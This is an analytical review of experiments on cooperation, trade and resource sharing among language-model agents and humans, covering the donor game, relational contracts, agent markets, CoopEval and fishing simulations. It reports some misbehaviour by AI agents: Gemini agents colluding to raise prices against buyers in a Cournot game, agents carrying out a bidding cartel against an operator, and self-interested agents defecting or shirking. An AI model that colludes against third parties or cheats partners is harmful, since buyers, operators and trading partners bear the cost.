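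*‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares growth maximisation with expected-utility theory on a standard investment problem. An investor divides their wealth between a risky asset, with expected return μ and volatility σ, and a safe asset that returns r. Growth is highest when the share in the risky asset is (μ − r)/σ². The standard version of expected-utility theory gives a share of (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures risk aversion, so the two agree only if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility). If the risky asset has an expected return of 7% and a volatility of 20%, and the safe asset returns 2%, an investor maximising growth would borrow to put 125% of their wealth into the risky asset. An investor with a γ of 3 would put in 42%. Toda's main complaint is that ergodicity economics makes few testable predictions and does not solve ordinary problems such as how much to save over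 a lifetime.

In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018, revised September 2026), Peters and Adamou accept that maximising growth is equivalent to maximising expected utility when the utility function matches the way wealth changes. The matching function is linear for additive changes and logarithmic for multiplicative ones, and under certain conditions other processes have matching functions too. In their view, circumstances therefore explain much of what economists attribute to personality. This can be tested by checking whether people become more cautious when a gamble changes from additive to multiplicative, as they should if the view is right.

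Peters and Adamou say that experiments support this prediction, and the *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023) cites laboratory results that differ from what expected-utility theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues had already questioned an early experiment of this kind. Participants made 312 choices, but only ten, drawn at random, determined their payment. Multiplicative gambles are also harder to assess, which could make people more cautious for reasons unrelated to growth.

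Both sides accept the figures in the pooling table but disagree about what a rational agent should maximise. An instruction such as "maximise your own resources" does not settle this, because it could mean maximising either the expected holding or typical growth. An agent that maximised its expected holding would have no reason to join a pool and would leave one after its first windfall. An agent that maximised typical growth would join, and would stay if it expected the game to last long enough.

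### The donor game

Resources can also compound through gifts. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donor game for 12 rounds. Each agent started with 10 units and alternated between donor and recipient. The donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. No pair met twice, but donors saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and a little about how the recipient's partner in that turn had behaved before.

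After each game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the population. Everyone then started again with 10 units, and this continued for ten generations. Every agent was told to maximise its own final holding, so the experiment compares populations that became more or less cooperative under the same self-interested instruction.

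In the next round, a recipient can pass on what it has received, which doubles it again. If every donor gives everything, the average holding rises from 10 to 15 in the first round and doubles in each of the other eleven, reaching 30,720. The following table, calculated from the rules, shows the average if all donors give the same share of their holdings in every round.

| Share given by every donor | Average final holding |
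|---|---|
| 10% | 19 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 44% | 238 |
| 54% | 554 |
| 70% | 2,240 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Vallinder and Hughes (2025) ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Averaged over the runs, only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations grew richer over the generations. All five GPT-4o populations declined. Gemini 1.5 Flash finished in between, and several of its runs improved before cooperation collapsed. In the short version of the paper presented at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, the chart scales run up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

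The Claude populations also differed greatly from one another. Three became cooperative and two did not. More cooperation came with a higher mean and more variation between runs, whereas in the trading experiment the cooperative population had the smaller spread. But these are different measures, because Wang and colleagues' standard deviations are for individual agents rather than run totals.

Part of the variation among the Claude runs is an effect of scale. Raising the share given from 10% to 20% adds 18 units to the average holding, while raising it from 70% to 80% adds more than 3,000, though both changes roughly double the holding. The average holding of a generous population would therefore vary by more units than that of a stingy one, even if their donation rates were equally steady. Taking the logarithm of the average holding would remove most of this effect, but not the difference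 between runs in which cooperation took hold and runs in which it failed.

Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of generosity at the start. In the two unsuccessful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave 44% and 47% on average. In the three successful runs, they gave 50%, 53% and 54%. This is suggestive, but if early generosity made no difference, the two unsuccessful runs would still be the two least generous a tenth of the time.

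The strategies changed as well. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with a donation of 40%, and one in the tenth generation planned to open with 62%. For two GPT-4o agents, the figures were 20% and 6%. In six generations of the most successful Claude run, the survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents they outlasted, which suggests that donors were rewarding generosity. This happened in only two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

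In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs. Claude populations became richer on average but still varied widely, even though Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Changing the multiplier on gifts to 1.5 or 3 did not change the ranking of the models' trends. Showing donors less of the history weakened the rise in cooperation among Claude agents.

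### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have directly repeated the donor game with models from 2025 or 2026, although a run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost only about $10. The ranking of the three companies' models may well have changed. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer was the best predictor of how cooperative a model was, but the differences between developers were unstable across model generations.

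The most similar recent study is the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Gifts in that experiment have a fixed cost and benefit, so earlier gains do not enlarge later ones, yet the Qwen3-235B runs still differed widely. Compounding can magnify differences between runs, but they can also arise without it.

It is also unclear how much of the change over generations came from the survival of richer agents. A model may tend to make strategies more generous, or less, whenever it rewrites them. Vallinder and Hughes saw signs of this: new Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents often gave less. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, controlled for this in an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their agents solved arithmetic problems, and the researchers replaced those that went bankrupt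 with agents whose prompts were altered copies of successful ones. In the control, they removed and copied agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it is large enough to make it plausible that rewriting alone can change behaviour.

The same study gives a reason to expect agents within a run to become alike. In a market that charged agents for the length of their answers, the final population descended from a single founder in eight of ten runs. Accuracy in this market fell to an average of 10% by the end, because short answers were profitable whatever the other agents did. In the donor game, however, generous agents benefit only if enough others reward them, so one population can settle on giving and another on withholding, even though both started with the same model and instructions.

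## How a stable exchange relationship creates value, and when it does not

No pair of agents met twice in the donor game, so a generous agent depended on strangers to reward it. Two agents that keep trading with each other can reward each other's honesty directly. Whether this keeps a purely self-interested agent honest depends on how likely the relationship is to continue and on what the agent could get elsewhere.

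### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose that after every round of the donation game, with its cost c and benefit b, there is a probability w of another one, and that each agent stops delivering for good once the other has breached. Two honest agents trade for 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so each earns (b − c)/(1 − w). An agent that breaches in the first round gets b and then nothing. Honesty therefore pays if

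(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, or w ≥ c/b.

With b = 4 and c = 1, the chance of another round must be at least 0.25 for a self-interested agent to keep cooperating. This threshold is low because a relationship with that chance of continuing lasts only 1.3 rounds on average. The threshold is the same against a tit-for-tat partner, because an agent that breaches once saves c now and loses b in the next round, if there is one.

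Milder punishment raises the threshold. If the partner permanently cuts trade by a share k, honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when w ≥ c/(c + k(b − c)). Based on how agents in Wang and colleagues' economy reacted to a small breach, the threshold would be 0.50 with the Claude agents as partners and 0.87 with the more lenient GPT-4o agents.

A known last round removes the incentive to cooperate. Nobody can punish a breach in that round, so two self-interested agents both withhold. Since they will withhold in the last round whatever happens before it, a breach in the second-last round also goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. For this reason, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a random draw after each round to determine whether the agents would play another.

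The backward reasoning holds only if each agent is certain that the other is purely self-interested. Suppose instead that, with probability p, the partner repays honesty even in the last round. An agent that delivers in the second-last round then gives up c for an expected gain of pb, so delivering is worthwhile if p ≥ c/b. With b = 4 and c = 1, a one-in-four chance of a cooperative partner is enough to keep a self-interested agent honest until the final round.

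An agent can also choose which round will be its last and default then. *The Emergence of Trust Networks under Uncertainty* (Cheshire and Cook, 2004) quotes a description of online traders who work hard to build a good reputation, arrange a series of large deals, default on all of them and return under another name.

### How new partners change the calculation

The threshold of c/b assumes that a cheater loses its only partner and never finds another. Suppose it finds a new, trusting partner with probability q in each later round. Every round it spends without a partner costs it b − c. Its search lasts one more round with probability w(1 − q), so the expected loss from a breach is (b − c) × w(1 − q)/[1 − w(1 − q)]. This is at least as large as the saving c if

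w(1 − q) ≥ c/b.

Suppose an agent gains b = 4 when its partner is honest, gives up c = 1 to be honest itself, and has a 90% chance of another round. It earns more by staying honest than by cheating as long as q, the chance each round that a cheater without a partner finds a new one, is no higher than 72%. If a new partner is always available, cheating earns more, however long the market lasts.

New partners can prevent this by starting slowly. If each insists on one round without trade, a cheater loses b − c in the next round, and honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when w ≥ c/(b − c), or one third in the example. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows that a buyer can also secure a seller's honesty by paying a higher price, because the seller then has more to lose if the buyer goes elsewhere. Trade does not always require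 excluding cheaters completely. In *Spontaneous Market Emergence*, Fafchamps (2003) drew on his surveys of African manufacturers and traders to build a model in which exchange can begin even though cheaters find new partners.

Records that follow an agent from partner to partner also lower q, but only if the agent can't discard them. Cheshire and Cook describe an experiment in which traders received either only bad marks or only good ones. Bad marks led to better goods at first, until traders with poor records began to take new identities. Good marks worked better in the long run because traders lost them if they changed their names. The operator of an AI agent can often rename it very easily, so a blacklist alone would probably be weak protection.

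### Trade among people without enforceable contracts

People commit to a trading partner mainly when a stranger could cheat them. In an experiment in *The Emergence of Exchange Structures* (Kollock, 1994), participants traded goods in two markets. In one, everyone knew the true value of the goods. In the other, buyers learned it only after negotiations ended, so sellers could misrepresent it. Participants in the second market were more likely to stay with partners who had proved honest, even though a new partner might have offered a more profitable deal. Cheshire and Cook compare the two markets with those for rice, which buyers can judge fairly easily, and rubber, which they cannot.

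Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, studied an experimental labour market with more workers than jobs. When nobody enforced contracts, the market broke up into "bilateral trading islands", pairs who traded with each other repeatedly. In the successful pairs, the firm shared its gains generously and the worker worked hard from the start. When the experimenters enforced contracts, most trades were one-off and neither side cared who the other was.

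In *Competition and Relational Contracts* (2008), the same researchers reversed the shortage by having ten firms compete for seven workers over 15 periods. A firm offered a wage between 1 and 100 and asked for an effort between 1 and 10. Each unit of effort was worth 10 to the firm and cost the worker more at higher levels of effort. After accepting, the worker could choose any effort. Everyone knew which period was the last, so purely self-interested players should have settled for an effort of 1 and a wage of 10 from the beginning.

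They did much better than that. The researchers ran five sessions of this market and five each of two variants, with 255 students in all. In one variant, the experimenters enforced the agreed effort. In the other, all participants got new identification numbers every period, so nobody could recognise or return to an earlier partner. Effort was much higher when participants kept their numbers. Because only the chance to form relationships differed, this is good evidence that relationships themselves created value. Wang and colleagues' trading experiment lacks this comparison, although the traders here were people.

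Effort fell sharply near the end when participants had permanent numbers, but not when the numbers changed. Some of the earlier effort was therefore an investment in future wages. However, effort did not collapse from the first period, contrary to what the backward reasoning predicts. Brown and colleagues consider the possibility that some workers are fair-minded and that firms cannot tell which.

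Workers in this market could easily switch firms, which should have made shirking attractive. Firms discouraged shirking by paying their current workers more than outside firms offered, provided the worker had performed well in the previous period. Outside firms offered less, apparently because they expected less effort from someone who had changed employers. Long relationships were less common than in the earlier market with unemployment, yet the market as a whole performed just as well. The number of lasting relationships is therefore a poor measure of how much value they create, since the prospect of a good relationship may lead a worker to perform well even if many relationships end early.

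### A marketplace of self-interested AI agents

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tests whether AI agents behave similarly, using a market of 18 agents based on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make only one of three goods. It lost 1 point of utility for every unit it made and gained 3 for every unit it consumed of the other two goods. It traded with seven to nine fixed neighbours and remembered how each had behaved. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Stocks shrank by a fifth every round, so hoarding was wasteful. Ng and Shen told each agent in its prompt that it had no loyalty to others, no obligation to cooperate and no goal except its own total utility.

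The market ran for 200 rounds. After every 50 rounds, Ng and Shen added defectors programmed never to deliver, until 16 of the 34 agents were defectors. The table shows the average utility of the original agents in each period under eight sets of rules.

| Rules | No defectors | 4 defectors | 8 defectors | 16 defectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
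| Agents can drop and add partners | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Formal complaints | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

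The agents in Ng and Shen's market mostly traded honestly, although the paper's introduction claims that unconstrained self-interested agents drift towards defection until the gains from trade collapse. With communication only, each agent earned about 6.4 points per round before the defectors arrived. An honest one-for-one swap brings each side 2 points after production costs, so each agent earned the equivalent of about three such swaps per round. If all of them had breached, none would have earned anything. Even when defectors made up nearly half of the market, utility was only 11% lower than at the start.

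The agents' instruction is enough to explain this. An agent that cheats keeps a unit of its own speciality, which cost 1 to make and which it can use only in another trade. A unit from a partner is worth 3. The threshold for honesty is therefore at most one third, and these agents met the same neighbours for up to 200 rounds.

Mediation added a neutral program that could carry out a trade. If both sides delegated the trade to it, neither could breach. The service was free, and agents used it for 58% of their trades. The published defection rate in the remaining trades was 0.0%. Ng and Shen suggest that the availability of mediation deterred breaches, but the agents may have used it with partners they distrusted and dealt directly with those they trusted.

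Dropping unreliable partners also helped, although less. Agents that could cut links and request new ones kept almost the same utility throughout. Agents with public reputation scores but without this option did worse than agents with communication alone. It is not obvious why the scores would do harm, since agents could always refuse an offer, and the difference may be due to chance.

Ng and Shen made only one run per condition, so chance could explain other gaps too. When they replaced the programmed defectors with clumsy adversaries controlled by a language model, utility under mediation was 14% higher. They think the adversaries inadvertently provided extra trade, but variation between runs could also explain the gain, and mediation's lead over partner choice is only slightly larger, at 15%. The most effective adversaries lowered utility by 13.3%. The rise from 359 to 407 under mediation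 is also hard to interpret, because the agents may have become better traders with practice and there was no 200-round run without defectors for comparison.

They attribute the poor result of paid punishment to agents leaving the punishing to others. But if nobody had punished anyone, the market should have performed like the one with communication only. Instead, utility was 41% lower in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed defectors appeared. Either the agents spent heavily on punishing one another, or two runs of this market can differ greatly.

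The most productive rules did not produce the most equal outcomes. The Gini coefficient was 0.221 under mediation and 0.068 under the regulator, which automatically warned, fined and suspended agents that breached often or traded too little. If outcomes were normally distributed, the 10th percentile would be about 775 points under mediation and 1,090 under the regulator. Someone sending a single agent into the market might then prefer the regulator, even though the mean was 21% higher under mediation.

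### The same partner or a new one each round

CoopEval seems to contradict the honest trading in this market. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. They told each model to maximise its own points and paired it with every other model. In games played only once and without supporting rules, recent models almost always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated with any regularity.

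Ng and Shen cite this as evidence that communication is not enough, but their agents dealt with familiar neighbours for 200 rounds even in the "communication only" market. The closest condition in CoopEval is therefore the one where partners play repeatedly, and the models cooperated much more in that condition.

The next table gives the results as welfare efficiency, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last two columns show the models that earned the least and the most.

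| Rules | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| Repeated games, same partner | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The same, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Single game with a mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Single game with a payment contract | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.14 |

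The second and third rows come close to the test that Brown and colleagues ran with people. Both rows use the same models, the same games and the same 80% chance of another round, and they differ only in whether agents keep the same partner. Keeping the same partner raised efficiency from 0.32 to 0.59. Each figure has a published margin of about ±0.14, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In theory, records of past behavior can support as much cooperation as a fixed partner. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these arrangements have a stable outcome in which everyone cooperates, provided that repeated interactions are likely enough to continue and records are detailed enough. The models did not reach this outcome when partners changed. They punished agents that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no record,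 which gives agents no reason to earn a good one. People may do better, since one earlier experiment found that they gave more when a third party, rather than the recipient, would repay them.

Varying the chance of another round between 70% and 90% made little difference to cooperation between fixed partners in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so continued cooperation is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is above 50%. The result is therefore consistent with the theory, but it does not show that the models calculate the value of future rounds. Testing chances below 50% would be more informative.

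Mediators and contracts produced the highest averages and also the widest gaps between models. Under contracts, one version of Gemini earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, because other models agreed to pay it. GPT-4o earned little under mediation. In some cases it identified delegating as its best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". With a fixed partner, the best and worst models were only 0.15 apart. In Ng and Shen's market, mediation also raised the mean and spread outcomes more widely than the regulator did.

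### What contracts leave to motive

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that it is necessary to build cooperative agents even if contracts and mediators can make self-interested ones cooperate, because no contract covers everything that matters. A contract must apply one rule to all situations it cannot distinguish. If the best action differs between those situations, the rule will be wrong in some of them.

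Huang and colleagues prove that self-interested agents fall short of the best total whichever available contract they use. The proof assumes that under every contract, the best joint action is sometimes not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one agent would gain by departing from it. The loss follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the result's importance depends on how often real agreements fit it. They accept that the assumption fails when a contract can specify everything.

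In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each also chooses between high and low effort. A contract can require cooperation but can't cover effort. They ran each of 30 scenarios five times with each of five models. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's, and gave a third set neither instruction. The table shows the average percentage of the possible joint gain that the agents achieved.

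| Contract | Self-interested | No instruction | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Written but not enforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced by a program | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Under the enforced contract, self-interested agents cooperated 82% of the time but often chose low effort, so they realised only 39% of the gain. When the researchers removed the effort choice, the gap between self-interested and cooperative agents shrank from about 60 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 16. The agents' motives therefore mattered much less when the contract covered every choice they could make.

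The near-perfect scores in the last column are weak evidence of good judgement, because the agents were told to maximise the group total in a game where that also served each of them well. More surprisingly, the models in the middle column, which had no selfish or cooperative instruction, rarely cooperated fully without a contract but realised almost nine tenths of the gain after agreeing on one that nobody enforced.

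An agent's motive has its clearest effect in the last round. Huang and colleagues model a cooperative agent as one that values its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. In the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, delivering costs the agent 1 and raises the total by 3, so an agent with λ above one third delivers even when no rounds remain. They estimated λ from the choices of five uninstructed models in single games, and it was close to zero for all but GPT-4o, which was also the exception in CoopEval.

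A lasting relationship is another way to close the gap. In the labour market of Brown and colleagues, no court could enforce effort either, but the firm saw the worker's effort after each period and could decide whether to rehire them. Huang and colleagues' agents played the effort game only once, so they could not form such a relationship. A self-interested agent in a long relationship might therefore depend less on a contract than their results suggest, as long as its partner eventually learns how much effort it made.

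In a human experiment reported in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) varied both trust and enforcement and found that trust can matter more when enforcement is strong. Stronger rules can make cooperation possible, but whether it happens still depends on what each side expects of the other. Binding agreements may, however, give partners less opportunity to learn about each other. In *Risk and trust in social exchange*, people developed stronger trust and commitment when they exchanged favours without negotiated agreements.

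Cooperative motives also leave an agent open to exploitation. Huang and colleagues warn that a single defector can bring down a cooperative group and come out ahead of the others, and they propose that agents should be able to verify one another's motives before working together. Until they can, a cooperative agent, like a self-interested one, has to rely on being able to stop trading with a partner that cheats.

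### Better offers forgone

Cheshire and Cook describe an experiment by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues in which participants could stay with their current partner or enter a pool of strangers. The expected return was higher among the strangers, but participants gave up sizeable gains by staying with their partner to avoid the risk of exploitation.

Avoiding strangers out of caution is reasonable when few rounds are left, but it lowers an agent's expected earnings when many are left. Suppose an agent earns 3 points per round with its present partner, and a stranger offers trades that would earn it 4. There is an even chance that the stranger will cheat, in which case the agent loses 1 point in the first round instead of gaining 3, and then returns to its old partner. With ten rounds left, trying the stranger earns on average 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 points more than staying. With three rounds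 left, it earns half a point less.

The old partner can change this calculation by refusing to take the agent back. If the stranger cheats and nobody else will trade, the agent loses 31 points over the ten rounds compared with staying, and the expected value of the trial falls from +3 to −10.5. Such a threat makes a relationship more stable by making it dangerous to leave, even if a better one is available.

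Agents can also keep agreements that no longer serve their purpose. Huang and colleagues had groups of five agents fish from a shared pond under contracts that the agents wrote themselves. Many contracts limited the catch to far below what the pond could sustain. In rounds where an enforced contract was demonstrably inefficient, the agents renegotiated it only 12% of the time.

### Newcomers shut out

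The practices that keep partners honest also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. If every relationship begins with a round without trade, an honest newcomer also loses that round. In the market with more jobs than workers, outside firms offered less to anyone who switched, whatever the reason. Cheshire and Cook recount that the Maghribi traders of the eleventh century could trade across the Mediterranean without reliable courts because their closed network expelled cheats. A closed network can do this only if it is difficult for outsiders to enter.

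A population of loyal pairs may have a high mean and a small spread among its established members, while agents without a partner earn almost nothing. An experiment with a fixed set of agents, such as Wang and colleagues' group of three, cannot show this problem because no agents arrive later. In Ng and Shen's market, all the later arrivals were defectors, so excluding them was always right. Adding honest newcomers would show how many good partners the established agents turn away.

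### Collusion

Steady cooperation between sellers can harm their buyers. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two agents based on Google's Gemini played a ten-round Cournot game, in which competing firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The paper's profit formula corresponds to a price of 15 minus total output, with no production costs. In a single round, two firms that each pursue their own profit produce 5 units each.

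The agents began there, and in the second round one cut its output to 4. The other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75, the level that maximises their joint profit. The next table shows the consequences, calculated from the formula. The buyers' gain is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay.

| | Competing | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Output per firm | 5 | 3.75 |
| Price | 5 | 7.5 |
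| Profit per firm | 25 | 28.1 |
| Buyers' gain | 50 | 28.1 |
| Total for firms and buyers | 100 | 84.4 |

The two firms together gain about 6 points and the buyers lose about 22. If the aggregate outcome covers only the agents, the cooperative pair looks 12.5% more successful, even though cooperation has reduced the total value, including the buyers' share, by about a sixth.

Like honest trade, this relationship depends on the prospect of future rounds. A firm that breaks the arrangement while its partner produces 3.75 can earn 31.6 in one round, but it earns only 25 per round once both compete again. Colluding therefore pays if the chance of another round is at least 53%. In the experiment, one agent raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth round and to 5.25 in the tenth, the known final round. This late defection benefited the buyers, though in honest trade it harms the trading partner.

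In the second game, an operator divides a shared resource, such as network capacity, in proportion to the agents' bids. Two equal agents that bid 0.5 each get half of the resource and a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half, and their net gain rises to 0.9. The lower bids create no new value, because they save the agents 0.8 in total and reduce the operator's income by the same amount, from 1.0 to 0.2. Yao and colleagues say this outcome maximizes social welfare, but their measure counts only the bidders' gains.

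The prompt for this game explained that lower bids would benefit all bidders, advised the agent to signal its willingness to cooperate, and told it to punish a partner that took advantage. Because the prompt supplied this plan, the result shows that the agents can carry out a plan to collude but doesn't show that they would think of one themselves. When Yao and colleagues told agents to consider only the current round, the agents competed as the theory predicts.

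Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* advises researchers to ask who benefits from cooperation and who bears its costs. A market rule that prevents harmful cooperation can also hinder useful cooperation. In Yao and colleagues' games with more than two agents, cooperation developed when each agent could see what every other had done, and failed when it could see only the total. Hiding individual actions might therefore protect buyers from a cartel, but it would also prevent an agent from finding out which partner had broken a promise.

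## Shared resources and survival: when each kind of population does better

In trade, an agent cooperates by delivering a good to a partner who values it more. When agents share a stock, such as the fish in a lake, an agent cooperates by taking less. Restraint can save a stock that regrows slowly, but agents can also go hungry by taking too little when fish are plentiful.

### Slow and fast regrowth

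Much of the work on how language models manage a shared stock builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Its agents repeatedly harvest a resource, discuss it and reflect on the results. Gupta and colleagues adopted GovSim's two measures, survival time and efficiency, but made the task harder. Their agents have to learn from experience how harvests translate into payoffs, which GovSim's agents already know.

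Ten villagers fish from a lake that can hold 300 fish. Each must eat a fixed amount per round and starves if its savings fall below zero. The villagers can punish one another and vote on a rule for the community. If F fish remain after a harvest, their number grows before the next round by

rF(1 − F/300).

The growth rate r is 0.2 in the "harsh" environment and 0.6 in the "rich" one. Growth is greatest when 150 fish remain, so the lake can yield at most 15 fish per round in the harsh environment and 45 in the rich one. The next table, calculated from the formula, shows what a cautious group and a greedier one would catch in the long run.

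| Share of the stock caught each round | Catch per villager, harsh | Catch per villager, rich |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 23% | 0 (the fish die out) | 4.5 |

The cautious group catches as much as the harsh lake can sustain, but little more than half of what the rich lake can sustain. Only the cautious group could survive indefinitely at the harsh lake if each villager had to eat 1 fish per round. At the rich lake, if each villager had to eat 3, only the greedier group could survive. The cautious villagers would starve even though their lake was more than four fifths full.

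More generally, if a group catches u fish for every fish it leaves, its long-run catch is 300u(1 − u/r) as long as u is below r. This is largest when u is r/2, so holding back raises a group's long-run catch if u is above r/2 and lowers it if u is already below.

Gupta and colleagues first tested simple rule-based villagers, with 100 runs per condition. Altruistic villagers began with 20% to 50% of the maximum fishing effort and selfish ones with 70% to 100%. Altruistic groups lasted longest in the harsh environment. Mixed groups lasted longest in the rich environment, where selfish groups also outlasted altruistic ones because altruists caught too little and starved. The researchers attribute the mixed groups' success to variety, which gives members more strategies to compare when copying the best.

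Stricter punishment, as well as fishing effort, may account for part of the selfish groups' success if the appendix's list of parameters is correct. In that list, selfish villagers punish 40% to 50% of the violations they find, compared with at most 10% for altruists, but elsewhere the appendix describes the selfish villagers as punishing less. Punishment generally prolonged survival at moderate growth rates.

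### Language models at the same lake

The researchers then replaced the rules with seven language models. Each villager started with a one-line belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Each condition had ten runs of up to 50 rounds.

In the harsh environment, starting with altruistic beliefs helped the larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, while groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever beliefs they started with. In the rich environment, smaller models often lasted longer when they started with selfish beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds regardless of their starting beliefs, and DeepSeek-R1 often reached the limit.

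Gupta and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in survival time each factor explained. The last row of the table is the remainder.

| Source of variation in survival time | Harsh | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 6% | 28% |
| Altruistic, mixed or selfish start | 2% | 2% |
| Particular combinations of model and start | 11% | 4% |
| Differences between runs of the same setup | 81% | 66% |

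The starting belief on its own explained very little, and its effect in the harsh environment was not statistically significant. Motives may still matter. The villagers could rewrite their beliefs every round, so a selfish starting belief is a weaker treatment than a selfish instruction that stays in the prompt.

Most of the variation was between runs of the same setup. One reason may be that a run ends as soon as any of the ten villagers starves, so a group with a high total catch can still have a short survival time if it shares the catch unevenly.

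The rules that villagers proposed suggest that the models differed because some learned faster than others from the state of the lake, though the evidence comes from single examples. In the published examples from the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o villagers both began by recommending full effort. DeepSeek-R1 villagers had cut their recommendation to 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o villagers took until round 30. After round 40, DeepSeek-R1 villagers cautiously raised theirs and proposed that richer villagers support poorer ones.

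For three of the models, the researchers also removed the vote, the information about other villagers' results, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups with only the information, which let them learn from successful peers, lasted 18, and groups with only the vote lasted 27. The published averages imply that groups with both lasted about 23 rounds, so adding the information to the vote seems to have shortened survival.

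Selfish groups that could only vote lasted 38 rounds. Gupta and colleagues infer that copying successful peers makes selfish societies less stable, because villagers imitate whoever has just caught the most. This is plausible, but their statistical test compares the selfish groups with all groups that could only vote. A direct test would compare selfish groups with and without copying.

### Help that goes to the least productive

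Cooperative agents can also lower the total by giving resources to agents that waste them. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) studied five agents running on small open models, three with about 4 billion parameters and two with 8 and 9 billion. Agents used energy for every token (a word or part of a word) they generated, and larger models used more per token. They earned 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions of increasing difficulty. An agent with no energy left shut down until another agent gave it some.

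Agents in one population aimed to maximise their own energy, while those in the other aimed to maximise the total energy of all agents. Each population had five runs of 30 rounds.

| Agent (billions of parameters) | Active rounds, self-interested | Active rounds, cooperative | Energy earned per unit spent, self-interested | Energy earned per unit spent, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (4) | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 |
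| 2 (4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| 3 (4) | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 4 (8) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 (9) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Self-interested agents never gave energy away. In the cooperative population, the two large models received about 12 gifts per run, and agent 1 used 29% of its turns to give. Together, the large models were active for about 10 more rounds than in the self-interested population, and the small models for about 7 fewer. Total active rounds therefore rose only from 109 to 112, but they were spread more evenly across agents, with the standard deviation of the agents' average active rounds falling from 10.4 to 7.1.

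However, the cooperative population did worse at its stated goal. It earned about 14,200 units of energy from questions per run, compared with about 18,200 for the self-interested population. These are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying each agent's average efficiency, spending and active rounds. They measure the group's loss better than the efficiency figures, which count a gift as spending by the donor but not as earnings by the recipient.

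The donation game helps explain the loss. A unit that agent 1 keeps remains part of the group's total. If agent 1 gives that unit to agent 4, which then spends it, agent 4 earns back only about 0.45 units. The benefit b is then less than half the cost c, and the donor also gives up a turn when it could have earned something. The large models lost energy in almost every version of the experiment. Pooling would have made more sense if they had merely been unlucky. The donors could have noticed these losses, because each agent could see the others' size, energy and five most recent results.

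Hansen and colleagues varied the rules one at a time. The totals and standard deviations below are calculated from their results.

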